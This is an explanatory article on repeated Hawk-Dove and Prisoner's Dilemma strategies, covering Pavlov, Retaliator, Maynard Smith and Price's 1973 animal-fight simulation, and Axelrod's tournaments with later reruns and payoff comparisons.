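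Pavlov, also known as Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, repeats a move that paid and changes one that did not. In Hawk-Dove, V and V/2 count as success, while 0 and (V − C)/2 count as failure. After an accidental attack, the attacker has won the whole resource, so it attacks again. The victim got nothing, so it switches to Hawk. They fight once, both switch to Dove, and the quarrel is over. These are the moves after player A attacks by accident in round 1:

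| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrite Tit for Tat, player A | **H** | D | D |
| Contrite Tit for Tat, player B | D | H | D |
| Pavlov, player A | **H** | H | D |
| Pavlov, player B | D | H | D |

The contrite pair loses nothing on average from an accident, since each player takes the resource once. The Pavlov pair fights once per accident, which lowers each player's average payoff from 1 to 0.96 when ε is 1% and C = 4.

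Against Always Hawk, a Contrite Tit for Tat player fights in every round after the first, just like Tit for Tat, because an opponent that never plays Dove never regains good standing. Pavlov switches moves every round, since neither yielding nor fighting brings success. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma on a Cycle* (2011) treats this as one of Pavlov's main faults, because Pavlov receives the sucker's payoff in every other round. When fights are costly, however, yielding is better than fighting, so Pavlov loses only half as much as Tit for Tat. The table gives average payoffs per round when C is 4, contests are very long and mistakes are very rare.

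| Strategy | Earns from its own kind | Earns from Always Hawk | Always Hawk earns from it | Always Dove earns from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 0.5 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Generous Tit for Tat (g = 1/3) | 1 | −0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| Contrite Tit for Tat | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Pavlov | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last column shows that Pavlov has another advantage, since Always Dove cannot drift into its population. When Pavlov attacks an Always Dove player by accident, it wins and keeps attacking until another accident stops it. Sigmund warns that unconditional cooperators can drift into a population of Contrite Tit for Tat. In Hawk-Dove they do slightly worse than the Contrite Tit for Tat players, because they never take their turn to attack after an accidental attack, but this disadvantage shrinks as mistakes get rarer.

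Contrite Tit for Tat is as open to deliberate turn-taking as Tit for Tat. Pavlov punishes a deliberate attack by fighting. By Sigmund's test, Pavlov is the best reply to itself in long contests if 2R is greater than T + P, which with Hawk-Dove payoffs means that C must be greater than V.

When the contest may end, two conditions must hold for Pavlov to be the best reply to itself after every possible history:

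- w must exceed V/C, or a deliberate attack pays;
- w must exceed 1 − V/C, or a player facing a Hawk would rather keep yielding than fight once to restore peace.

With V = 2 and C = 4, both thresholds are 1/2, so Pavlov can be an ESS when mistakes are always possible. Always Hawk can be an ESS only when C is low. If C is 1 instead, Always Hawk invades Pavlov because it averages 1.25 against Pavlov players, who earn only 1 from each other.

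Pavlov can also invade the even mixture of Always Hawk and Always Dove that defeats Tit for Tat when C is 4. In a very long contest with occasional mistakes, a Pavlov player attacks in half of the rounds against either opponent. It averages −0.5 against Always Hawk and 1.5 against Always Dove, or 0.5 overall, the same as the residents. Once a few Pavlov players have appeared by chance, they earn about 1 from each other, while the residents earn only 0.5 from them, so Pavlov takes over. In shorter contests Pavlov must start with more players, because it takes time to start exploiting Always Dove.

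### Studies of Chicken and Snowdrift

Carlsson and Jönsson (2002), in *Differences between the iterated prisoner's dilemma and the chicken game*, compared the two games under noise, meaning random mistakes. *Conflicts in Information Ecosystems*, a thesis on software agents, concludes from simulations that games like Chicken favor more complex and generous strategies, while Tit for Tat, which it counts as non-generous, is often the most successful in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Another thesis on software agents, *Game Theory and Agents*, concludes that generous strategies are favored by a change from the Prisoner's Dilemma to Chicken and by added noise. In its example of a traffic intersection, a generous strategy succeeded in the Chicken part of the game, where agents were unsure of the outcome. This fits the calculation for two Tit for Tat players, whose loss from mistakes, C/8, grows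 with the harm done by each fight.

Doebeli and Hauert review work on the Snowdrift game, in which a snowdrift blocks the road for two drivers. Clearing it is worth b to each driver and costs c, which they split if both shovel. When b is greater than c, the game is equivalent to Hawk-Dove with costly fights. If V is c and C is 2b − c, every Snowdrift payoff equals the Hawk-Dove payoff plus b − c.

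In 2005 Doebeli and Hauert could cite only a few studies of repeated Snowdrift. Posch and colleagues (1999) showed that Pavlov can establish cooperation in both Snowdrift and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Dubois and Giraldeau (2003) suggested that repetition generally makes players less aggressive. McElreath modeled players who met a new opponent in every round but knew its reputation. A strategy that attacked only aggressive opponents and those in bad standing often did well. Doebeli and Hauert concluded that repetition may generally help cooperation in Snowdrift, but that its role needed more study.

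A later study by Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues tested all sixteen deterministic rules that respond to both players' last moves, with a small chance of error. Mixtures of several rules usually won when taking turns at the aggressive move gave a higher average payoff than sharing. In some mixtures the players swap roles every round, and in others one player keeps attacking while the other keeps yielding. After a mistake, they return to their pattern within a round or two. Plain Hawk-Dove is exactly on the border of this condition, because taking turns and sharing give the same average payoff.

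*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* finds a similar border. In populations of 1,000 with frequent mutation, strategies that remember one round earn less than the maximum in some Snowdrift games where players do best by taking turns. Strategies that remember two rounds reach the maximum in almost every game. Players limited to the sixteen one-round strategies that never randomize do not reach the maximum in any Snowdrift game. Pavlov is one of these sixteen, so evolution may not lead a population to it, even though it can resist invaders when fights do serious harm.

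## Retaliators in the first simulated animal fights, 1973

Biologists were studying retaliation several years before Axelrod ran his tournaments, because it seemed to explain why so many animals fight with restraint. Maynard Smith and Price set out to explain this restraint, and their examples included snakes, deer and oryx. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer crash antlers but hold off when an opponent turns and exposes its side. The Arabian oryx's horns point so far backwards that two males have to kneel to fight.

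Price came up with the idea of retaliation. According to Leimar and McNamara, he knew the Cold War theories of deterrence well and had a contract for a book on the subject, which he never finished. In 1968 he sent *Nature* a manuscript on antlers and combat, which the journal rejected as too long. Sigmund (2005), in *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory*, dates the manuscript to 1970 and says that Maynard Smith, who had reviewed it, then went to Chicago for three months, where he formally defined an ESS and applied the definition to a game between Hawks, Doves and Retaliators. When he wanted to cite Price, he found that Price had published nothing, and the two wrote the paper together.

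### The rules of the simulation

Two animals take turns. On each turn, an animal can use conventional tactics, such as threats or wrestling, use dangerous tactics, or retreat. A dangerous move has a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, which must then retreat. A retreat ends the fight and gives the other animal the prize. A fight can last many moves, but there is only one prize, so it corresponds to a single round of a repeated Hawk-Dove contest. The animals remember nothing from earlier fights.

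Maynard Smith and Price programmed five strategies:

- Mouse uses only conventional tactics and retreats as soon as its opponent turns dangerous. It is the forerunner of Dove.
- Hawk uses dangerous tactics at every move until it wins or suffers a serious injury.
- Bully attacks an opponent that is behaving conventionally, reverts to conventional tactics if the opponent hits back, and retreats at the second dangerous move it receives.
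- Retaliator behaves conventionally but answers each dangerous move with one of its own.
- Prober-Retaliator is a Retaliator that also makes an unprovoked attack 5% of the time. It keeps attacking if the opponent does not respond, and stops if the opponent hits back.

An animal gains 60 points for winning and loses 100 for a serious injury. It loses 2 points for a scratch each time its opponent makes a dangerous move that does not seriously injure it. Any animal that avoids serious injury also gains up to 20 points for the time and energy saved by a short fight. An animal that retreats unhurt loses no points.

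Two Hawks exchange ten blows on average, nine that scratch and one that injures. Together they gain 60 and lose 118, and the winner's bonus for a quick fight brings the total to about −39, or −19.5 each. Fights are therefore costly in the sense used so far.

The computer ran 2,000 fights for each of the fifteen possible pairings. Each row of the table gives the average payoffs of the five strategies against one opponent.

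| Opponent | Mouse earns | Hawk earns | Bully earns | Retaliator earns | Prober-Retaliator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mouse** | 29.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 29.0 | 56.7 |
| **Hawk** | 19.5 | −19.5 | 4.9 | −22.3 | −20.1 |
| **Bully** | 19.5 | 74.6 | 41.5 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
| **Retaliator** | 29.0 | −18.1 | 11.9 | 29.0 | 26.9 |
| **Prober-Retaliator** | 17.2 | −18.9 | 11.2 | 23.1 | 21.9 |

### Who can invade whom

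Each row also shows which strategy does best when almost everyone in the population plays that opponent's strategy. Among Hawks, a Mouse earns 19.5 and a Bully 4.9, while the Hawks themselves lose 19.5, so Hawk is not an ESS. Here too, only the strategies that give way can invade, because Retaliators and Prober-Retaliators earn slightly less than the Hawks.

Three strategies can invade Mouse, and three can invade Bully. In a population of Retaliators, no strategy earns more than the residents' 29.0. Hawk, which gets 80.0 against a Mouse, loses 18.1 against a Retaliator. Maynard Smith and Price therefore called Retaliator an evolutionarily stable strategy, but noted that Mouse does equally well. Retaliator does not meet the definition in their own paper, because a Mouse also earns as much against another Mouse as a Retaliator does.

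Prober-Retaliator is not quite stable, since in a population of Prober-Retaliators, a Retaliator gets a payoff of 23.1 and the residents get 21.9. Unprovoked attacks increase an animal's payoff only against Mouse. Maynard Smith and Price calculated that Prober-Retaliator replaces Retaliator once Mouse makes up more than 7% of the population. They pointed out that young, old, sick and injured animals may behave like Mouse whatever their genes. The same payoffs imply that Retaliator prevails if Mouse falls below about 4%. Between those two levels, whichever of the two strategies is already common enough remains more common.

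The best response to a Hawk is to retreat at once, so an animal gains if its rivals believe it is reckless. Maynard Smith and Price thought this might explain why some threat displays look like uncontrollable rage. They suggested that the best sign of madness is one that no sane animal can fake, because rivals should learn to ignore bluffs. They gave a possible example in musth in male elephants, when a dark fluid runs down the face and other elephants keep away.

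Maynard Smith and Price expected moderate changes in the numbers to make no difference, but large changes can favor Hawk. If a single dangerous move injures 90% of the time, whoever strikes first nearly always wins, and Hawk becomes an ESS. Hawk also does best if retreating is as bad as being injured, as it would be for an animal that fights only one battle in its life. Leimar and McNamara think later research has made this second point the central one, because an animal's prospects of reproducing after the fight determine how dangerous fights become, and the threat of retaliation is not crucial. They also credit Geoff Parker with the idea that displays and pushing matches let rivals judge each other's strength, which the 1973 simulation left out by making all the animals equally strong.

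### Corrections and a mixture that keeps Hawks

Leimar and McNamara note that critics soon questioned whether the conclusion about Retaliator was numerically correct. Even if every number in the table is correct, a population of 58% Hawks and 42% Bullies is also stable. Both earn 20.4 there, while a Mouse earns 19.5, a Prober-Retaliator 13.6 and a Retaliator 11.4. Retaliators entering this mixture would have to make up about 35% of the population to earn more than the Bullies.

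Hawks may therefore persist even though Hawk fails as a pure strategy. Maynard Smith and Price expected the population to consist mainly of Retaliators or Prober-Retaliators, but by their own figures that depends on the starting mix of strategies. The Hawk-Bully mixture's lead over Mouse is small enough to be due to chance, since averages over 2,000 such fights can easily be off by a point or two, but its lead over Retaliator is much too large for that.

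Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981), in *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, replaced the simulated averages with simple formulas for the value of the prize, the cost of injury and the cost of lost time, and followed all five strategies under the replicator dynamics. They found three cases:

- If the prize is worth more than an injury costs, any population that starts with all five strategies ends up all Retaliator.
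- If the prize is worth less than an injury but more than the lost time, Retaliator is again stable, except that Mouse can drift in. Schuster and colleagues took this result from an analysis by Zeeman.
- If the prize is worth less than the lost time, Retaliators waste too much time displaying to each other. Bullies, which quit early, then coexist with them. With the payoffs that Schuster and colleagues chose as an illustration, the population settles at one third Bully and two thirds Retaliator.

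The stable mixture of Hawks and Bullies disappears in the formulas because they give a Retaliator the same payoff against a Bully as a Hawk gets. In the simulation, a Retaliator gets only 57.1 against a Bully, compared with a Hawk's 74.6, because it returns to conventional tactics when the Bully does, which invites a second attack.

### The Hawk-Dove-Retaliator game

Later authors usually analyze a version that keeps three of the strategies and uses the payoffs of the one-round game. A Retaliator fights a Hawk and shares with any other opponent.

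| | Against Hawk | Against Dove | Against Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 | V | (V − C)/2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 | V/2 |
| **Retaliator** | (V − C)/2 | V/2 | V/2 |

Retaliator is collectively stable for any value of C, but it is not an ESS because Dove ties with it. Kleshnina, McKerral and colleagues (2022), in *Shifts in evolutionary balance of phenotypes under environmental changes*, describe any mixture of Doves and Retaliators as stable but easily upset. But such a mixture keeps Hawks out only if Retaliators make up more than V/(V + C) of it, which is one third when V = 2 and C = 4.

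When C is greater than V, the game has an ESS, the familiar mixture with a share V/C of Hawks and the rest Doves. A Retaliator that enters this mixture earns exactly 0, because what it loses by fighting the Hawks cancels what it gains by sharing with the Doves. With V = 2 and C = 4, the residents earn 0.5 each. (The mixture is an ESS only because the list is so short. With the 1973 payoffs, Hawk and Mouse would balance at about 57% Hawk and earn 23.6 each, but a Bully would earn 37.4 among them.)

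Which outcome a population reaches depends on how many Doves and Hawks there are for each Retaliator. Call these numbers u and v. As long as any Hawks remain, Doves gain on Retaliators, since they avoid costly fights. Hawks lose ground to Retaliators only while u is below C/V. Solving the replicator equations shows that the Hawks die out if u starts below C/V and

v < [C ln(C/(uV)) − (C − uV)]/(C − V).

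With V = 2 and C = 4, Hawks can die out even if they start at 78% of the population, provided there is one Dove for every ten Retaliators. If Doves and Retaliators are equally common, Hawks die out only if they start below about 16%. Otherwise the Retaliators die out and the population settles at half Hawks and half Doves.

When C is less than V, Hawk can no longer resist invasion by Retaliator. A lone Retaliator among Hawks fights every time, as they do, and earns the same. Once a few Retaliators have appeared by chance, they share the resource when they meet each other and earn more than the Hawks, so they take over.

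### Changing environments

In an unfamiliar environment, an animal may fail to carry out its strategy. *Evolutionary games under incompetence* (Kleshnina, Filar and colleagues, 2017) models animals that make fewer such errors as they adapt. In its Hawk-Dove example, V is 2 and C is 4. At first, the "Hawks" play Hawk 30% of the time and the "Doves" play Hawk 60% of the time. As the animals improve, the population passes through a stage in which only the Dove type survives, then one in which only the Hawk type survives, before settling at half of each.

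The animals' behavior changes much less than these takeovers suggest. Whenever the two types coexist, half of all moves are Hawk, a share equal to V/C. In the stages between, both types attack less than half the time and the type that attacks more often wins, so the share of Hawk moves never falls below 46%.

The 2022 study adds Retaliators and lets the environment change, with V = 1 and C = 2. Under regular seasonal changes, the shares of Hawks and Doves rise and fall with the seasons around their usual balance. After a sudden, lasting change, the Hawk type takes over if there are only two types, while the Dove type takes over in the main example with three. By then the Dove type picks one of the three behaviours at random, so its takeover does not show that peaceful behaviour succeeds. For some settings the Retaliator type takes over instead, most often when the change is drastic and Retaliators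 seldom depart from their rule.

### Retaliator and Tit for Tat

Kleshnina and her coauthors treat Retaliator as another name for Tit for Tat, and the "Retaliator" in Geritz's exercise does follow the Tit for Tat rule. The original Retaliator is a different strategy that hits back during the same fight, before either animal has taken the prize, and needs no memory of past opponents. Tit for Tat gives up the prize first and hits back in the next round, so it has to recognize the attacker when they meet again.

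The simulated Retaliator also has a disadvantage because it lets a Hawk strike first. If every blow has a 10% chance of ending the fight, the animal that strikes first wins 10 times out of 19. This disadvantage is small compared with giving up a whole prize.

In a long contest, one lost prize matters little to the average. Multiplying the contest payoffs by 1 − w turns them into average payoffs per round. Always Hawk then gets (1 − w)V + w(V − C)/2 against Tit for Tat, and Tit for Tat gets w(V − C)/2. As w approaches 1, both approach (V − C)/2, the entry for Hawk and Retaliator in the three-strategy table. The other pairings, including those with Always Dove, match that table at every w. These are the averages for V = 2 and C = 4:

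| | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 | w = 0.99 | Hawk-Dove-Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Hawk against Tit for Tat | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.97 | −1 |
| Tit for Tat against Always Hawk | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.99 | −1 |

Tit for Tat's payoffs approach Retaliator's as contests get longer, but the two strategies still differ in some of the conditions under which they can invade. When an injury takes away less than the prize is worth, a lone Tit for Tat player cannot invade a population of Always Hawk, however long contests last. A lone Retaliator ties with the Hawks and can drift in. The starting share that Tit for Tat needs shrinks towards zero as w, the probability of another round, approaches 1, so in very long contests even a tiny group of Tit for Tat players can invade, as Retaliators can.

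When fights are costly, Tit for Tat can invade a population of Hawks at once, while a Retaliator only ties.

A rival that alternates between attacking and yielding can exploit Tit for Tat, because the rival's first attack meets no resistance, but it can't exploit Retaliator, which resists every attack as it happens. This is why Retaliator is collectively stable in its game, while Tit for Tat is never collectively stable in repeated Hawk-Dove.

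## Axelrod's Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments and what they can say about Hawk-Dove

Axelrod organized his two computer tournaments because existing research offered little guidance on how to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma well. Most experiments recorded the choices of people seeing the game for the first time, so he asked people who had published on game theory to write their best strategy as a program.

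### The first tournament

Psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists submitted fourteen programs. As Axelrod (1984) explains in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the tournament was a round robin in which every program played every other program, a copy of itself, and Random, which cooperated or defected with equal probability in every round. Each contest lasted exactly 200 rounds, and the entrants knew this. In each round, a program scored 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Its result was its average score per contest. Axelrod ran the tournament five times to even out the effects of chance.

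Two programs that always cooperate score 600 points each in a contest, and two that always defect score 200 each. Tit for Tat, entered by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest program and won with an average of 504. The runner-up, by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, averaged 500. Axelrod calls a program "nice" if it is never the first to defect, except perhaps in the last few rounds. The eight nice programs took the first eight places, with averages from 472 to 504, and the best of the others averaged 401.

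Nobody entered Always Hawk, which this literature calls Always Defect, in the first tournament. Two copies of it would score exactly 200 each, and no entry scored that against itself in the score table in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015). The tournament is therefore evidence about programs that attack some of the time.

The nice programs all scored close to 600 with each other, so their ranking depended on how they did against the rest. Two low-scoring programs accounted for most of the differences. One was Downing, which estimates how its opponent responds to each of its moves and then picks the move that should score highest in the long run. Its initial estimates treat its own moves as having no influence, so it defects in the first two rounds. Tit for Tat answers each defection once, Downing's estimates then favor cooperation, and both programs end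 up with 597. Grim, entered by James Friedman, defects forever after its opponent's first defection. It scored only 207 against Downing and came seventh in the tournament.

Another program, Joss, plays like Tit for Tat but defects without provocation 10% of the time. In a contest between the two that Axelrod prints in full, Joss first did this in round 6, and the programs then took turns defecting until Joss did it again in round 25. Both defected in every remaining round. Joss finished with 241 points and Tit for Tat with 236, while steady cooperation would have earned each of them 600. Mistakes between two Tit for Tat players produce the same pattern, but Joss's unprovoked defections are part of its strategy.

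Axelrod concluded that the entrants had not been forgiving enough. The more forgiving Tit for Two Tats, which he had sent to entrants as a sample program to show the required format, would have won if anyone had entered it.

### The second tournament

Axelrod circulated these results and invited new entries. He received 62 programs from six countries, mostly from computer hobbyists, and again added Random to the field. Anatol Rapoport resubmitted Tit for Tat, and it won again.

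The main change was that players no longer knew when a contest would end. The rules gave each round a 0.346% chance of being the last, which makes w about 0.9965 and the median contest 200 rounds. In practice, Axelrod drew five lengths in advance and used the same five for every pair. His report lists only four of them (63, 77, 151 and 308). Knight, Campbell and colleagues infer from the stated average of 151 that the fifth was 156 (*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, 2025).

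Knight and colleagues recovered the original Fortran programs and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat averaged 2.878 points a round, or about 435 in a contest of average length. A program by Otto Borufsen came second with 2.861, less than three points behind per contest. Programs cooperated on 75% of moves overall. The most aggressive programs, those that cooperated less than half the time, made up the bottom 14% of the ranking.

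Tit for Two Tats would have won the first tournament, but when Maynard Smith entered it in the second, it came only 24th. Some of the new programs were designed to exploit forgiving opponents. Tester, for example, defects in the first round. If the opponent retaliates, Tester cooperates and then plays Tit for Tat. If not, it soon starts defecting in every other round. Because Tester never defects twice in a row against Tit for Two Tats, Tit for Two Tats never retaliates, and it gets 3 points from every two rounds while Tester gets 8. Tester came 46th because most opponents did retaliate. The best amount of forgiveness thus depended on which other programs had entered.

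### Total points and contests won

Tit for Tat cannot outscore its opponent in a contest. It defects only after the opponent has defected, so it can never exploit the opponent more often than the opponent exploits it. The two either finish level or Tit for Tat finishes behind by T − S, which is 5 points with Axelrod's payoffs and V in Hawk-Dove. According to the scores in Rapoport and colleagues, it drew with seven of its fourteen opponents in the first tournament and lost to the other seven. Those losses totaled 29 points, in a tournament where a player could score 600 in a single contest.

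No opponent can finish ahead of Always Hawk, because it never cooperates with a defector. Over 200 rounds it beats Tit for Tat by 204 to 199, but its score is almost 400 points below the 600 that each player gets when two Tit for Tat players meet.

Other programs also ranked differently by wins and by points. Joss won 12 of its 14 contests, more than any other entry, but came twelfth on points. Rapoport and colleagues name a program by Scott Feld as the leader in wins, but by their own scores Feld's program won ten contests and Joss won twelve. They found essentially no correlation between the two rankings in the first tournament. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs and random mistakes, they found a correlation of −0.45, so programs that won more contests tended to collect fewer points.

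Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin's 2012 tournament included Extort-2, a strategy designed to gain more than its opponent from any improvement in their joint results. Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments* reports that Extort-2 ranked second of the 19 strategies in wins but 18th in points. The strategy with the most points ranked 16th in wins.

Rapoport and colleagues point out that most sports decide a championship by wins and that Axelrod never justified using points. Points make sense for animals because, in a large population, a strategy spreads if its players leave more offspring than average, and outscoring one particular opponent barely changes that average. If there were only two animals, outscoring the opponent would be all that mattered, and Always Hawk would be very hard to beat.

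### The ecological tournament

A round robin gives every opponent equal weight, however badly it plays, so a program can do well by exploiting weak entries that would soon disappear in nature. To account for this, Axelrod ran an ecological version with the entries from the second tournament. All the programs start with equal shares of a population. In each generation, a program's average score depends on how common its various opponents are, and its share in the next generation is proportional to its present share multiplied by that score. No new programs enter, so the method shows which existing strategies last but does not test whether new ones could invade.

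Three strategies are enough to show what can happen. Suppose that Tit for Tat, Always Hawk and Always Dove start with a third of the population each, and that contests last 200 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs. Always Hawk wins the round robin with an average of 468, ahead of Tit for Tat with 466 and Always Dove with 400. More than two thirds of its points come from Always Dove, which gives it 1,000 in every contest. The shares then change as follows:

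| Generation | Tit for Tat | Always Hawk | Always Dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 37% | 36% | 27% |
| 7 | 53% | 26% | 21% |
| 10 | 68% | 12% | 20% |
| 15 | 78% | 1% | 21% |

Always Hawk grows for two generations and then declines because the players it exploits become rarer. By the tenth generation, it averages 365 points per contest, while Tit for Tat averages 552. A fifth of the population still plays Always Dove at the end because no strategy is left to exploit it.

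Axelrod saw the same rise and fall in a program by Paul Harrington, which came eighth in the second tournament and was the only one in the top fifteen that was not nice. Its share grew for about 200 generations, until the programs it exploited had become rare, and by the thousandth generation it was practically extinct. By then Tit for Tat was the most common program and was still growing faster than any other.

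Mathieu and Delahaye (2017), in *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested whole classes of strategies so that the results would not depend on who happened to enter. One class contains all 32 deterministic rules that use only each player's last move. Always Hawk won the round robin among these rules, with 1,000 rounds per contest, because many of them respond badly or not at all to an attack. When the population was allowed to evolve, Always Hawk lost its lead, and Grim, Tit for Tat and Pavlov did well.

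Mathieu and Delahaye also matched 10,000 Always Hawk players against smaller and smaller groups made up of ten successful strategies, including Tit for Tat. Always Hawk survived only when the group had fewer than about 75 members. Based on the payoffs alone, roughly five Tit for Tat players should be enough to eliminate Always Hawk in contests of this length. The higher figure probably comes from rounding. If the program rounds offspring down to whole players, a group of 70 that should grow by 0.9 of a player doesn't grow at all.

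### How much depended on the format and the field

Rapoport and colleagues tested whether Tit for Tat would have won the first tournament under a different format. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five and put the three group winners in a final. Using the original scores, they did this for all 756,756 ways of forming the groups. Tit for Tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11% of the time. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30%, and a program by William Stein and Amnon Rapoport won 25%.

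The reason lies in the last two rounds. The scores of these two programs fit a rule that cooperates with a cooperative opponent through round 198 and then defects twice, which beats Tit for Tat by 600 points to 595. Those five points decided the result in a final between nice programs, but they hardly mattered in the full tournament, where a program could gain or lose hundreds against Downing. This format rewards knowing when the contest will end. Programs in the second tournament couldn't know that, and animals rarely do.

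The result of Axelrod's second tournament holds up fairly well in reruns. Tit for Tat won 63% of the 25,000 reruns by Knight and colleagues, and Borufsen's program won 31%, so Axelrod might have announced a different winner with other random numbers. Danny Champion's program, originally second, fell to twelfth. Knight and colleagues corrected an error in the surviving code that let information from one contest carry over into the next, but they can't tell whether it affected the results in 1980.

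They then added strategies from a modern collection of 209. With one newcomer, Tit for Tat still won 85% of the tournaments. With two, three and four newcomers, it won 72%, 61% and 75%. It still usually wins when most of its opponents are the original ones. Many of the original entrants knew the result of the first tournament and had designed their programs to resemble Tit for Tat or to do well when paired with it.

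When all 272 strategies played together, Borufsen's program came 16th, ahead of Tit for Tat and every other original entry. Most of the top places went to strategies trained by computer against large numbers of opponents. Borufsen's program behaves much like Tit for Tat but can break out of mutual defection and of taking turns defecting. Every 25 rounds it also checks whether the opponent seems random or very aggressive, and if so it switches to defecting. These additions helped little in 1980, but with a 1% chance of error in each move, they lifted the program above Tit for Tat even among the original entries, where it came tenth.

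Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, varied the field more thoroughly. They drew between 3 and 195 strategies at random from a list of 195 and had them play four tournaments: one with a fixed number of rounds, one with errors, one with a random ending and one with both errors and a random ending. They repeated this about 11,400 times, for a total of about 45,600 tournaments. No strategy did well in all four kinds. In an earlier version of the study, Glynatsi and Knight (2020), *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, Tit for Tat typically ranked about a third of the way down in tournaments with a fixed number of rounds and no errors.

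Always Hawk's results depended mainly on the length of the contests. In the 2020 version, the chance that a contest would end after any given round could be anything from 0 to 1, so half of the tournaments with random endings had contests averaging less than two rounds. Always Hawk had the second-best typical rank of the 195 strategies in the tournaments with random endings. In those where the chance of ending was below 10%, defecting strategies no longer dominated the top places. This is expected in theory, because with Axelrod's payoffs Always Hawk can invade Tit for Tat only if w is below 1/2.

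### Axelrod's payoffs and Hawk-Dove payoffs

Changing the payoffs can change the result even within the Prisoner's Dilemma. Rapoport and colleagues cite experiments from 1965 in which people's rate of cooperation ranged from 27% to 77% across seven versions of the game. They also cite simulations by Tobias Kretz (2011), in which different payoffs produced different winning strategies.

No Hawk-Dove game has Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Setting V to 5 and C to 3 gives the right values for T and S and gives two Hawks 1 each, but two Doves then get 2.5 each instead of 3. Rescaling the payoffs doesn't help, because T + S equals 2R in every Hawk-Dove game on any scale. Axelrod's tournaments therefore used a game very close to a Hawk-Dove game in which C is only 0.6 times V, with an extra half point for each player when both cooperate.

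That bonus makes taking turns worse than steady cooperation. Over two rounds of Axelrod's game, a player gets 5 by alternating with its opponent and 6 by cooperating steadily. In Hawk-Dove with V = 5, it gets 5 either way. A first attack on Tit for Tat therefore loses points over a long contest in Axelrod's game but brings a small gain in Hawk-Dove, so Tit for Tat is never collectively stable in Hawk-Dove.

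With costly fights, mutual aggression also becomes the worst result for a player instead of the second worst. If V is 5 and C is 10, it brings −2.5 a round. The next table repeats the three-strategy example for both Hawk-Dove games. It gives each strategy's average score in the round robin and the population that results from equal starting shares. (With costly fights some totals are negative and can't represent numbers of offspring, so the same constant has to be added to every score.)

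| Payoffs | Tit for Tat | Always Hawk | Always Dove | Final population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's 5, 3, 1, 0 | 466 | 468 | 400 | 79% Tit for Tat, 21% Always Dove |
| Hawk-Dove, V = 5, C = 3 | 400 | 468 | 333 | 92% Tit for Tat, 8% Always Dove |
| Hawk-Dove, V = 5, C = 10 | 168 | 3 | 333 | half Always Hawk, half Always Dove |

Axelrod's ecological result also holds in Hawk-Dove when fights do little damage. Always Hawk starts with a bigger lead because the peaceful strategies have lost their bonus. It grows to almost half of the population, then disappears once it has no strategies left to exploit.

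With costly fights, the order of events is reversed. Always Dove wins the round robin and Always Hawk comes last. Under the replicator dynamics, Always Hawk's share at first shrinks to about 16%, while Always Dove, which avoids every fight, takes share from Tit for Tat. Once Tit for Tat makes up less than a third of the peaceful players, Always Hawk's share starts to grow again, and Tit for Tat dies out. Tit for Tat could have survived from a different starting mix, such as one with very few Always Dove players. A tournament organizer who stopped after the round robin would have missed Always Hawk's recovery to half of the population.

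Mathieu and Delahaye later used Hawk-Dove payoffs, apparently without intending to. To check whether their rankings depended on Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they replaced them with 2, 1, 0 and 0, taken from a British television game show. These are the payoffs of a Hawk-Dove game in which V and C are both 2. The leading strategies among the 66 tested stayed almost the same, which suggests that removing the penalty for taking turns makes little practical difference in a large mixed field. The test can't show what happens when C is greater than V, because when they are equal a player loses nothing by fighting a Hawk instead of yielding.

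Rescoring the old contests with costly fights wouldn't settle the matter either, because some programs, such as Downing, use the payoffs to choose their moves. If Downing found that its opponent defected regardless of Downing's own moves, it would defect too under Axelrod's payoffs, scoring 1 point a round instead of 0. With V = 5 and C = 10, it would yield, scoring 0 instead of −2.5, and an Always Hawk opponent would take the whole resource in almost every round.

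### Which of Axelrod's advice survives

Axelrod drew four pieces of advice from the tournaments: don't be the first to defect, reciprocate both cooperation and defection, don't envy the other player's score, and don't be too clever. He also credited Tit for Tat with being forgiving and easy for others to understand. Glynatsi and colleagues' findings support part of this advice. The winning strategies they studied were usually nice when there were no errors or when contests were long. They retaliated readily in short contests and were more generous when there were errors. But many were also complicated and a little envious, contrary to Axelrod's advice.

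Niceness is safer advice in Axelrod's game than in Hawk-Dove, where an attacker loses nothing by provoking Tit for Tat into taking turns playing Hawk. In Hawk-Dove, attacking first is a mistake only against opponents that punish it more severely, such as Grim when fights do little damage or Pavlov when they do a lot.

The advice to retaliate gets weaker as fights become more harmful, because hitting back at a persistent attacker beats yielding only when fights do little harm. Over 200 rounds against Always Hawk with Axelrod's payoffs, Tit for Tat scores 199 and Always Dove scores 0. With V = 5 and C = 10, Tit for Tat scores −497.5 and Always Dove still scores 0.

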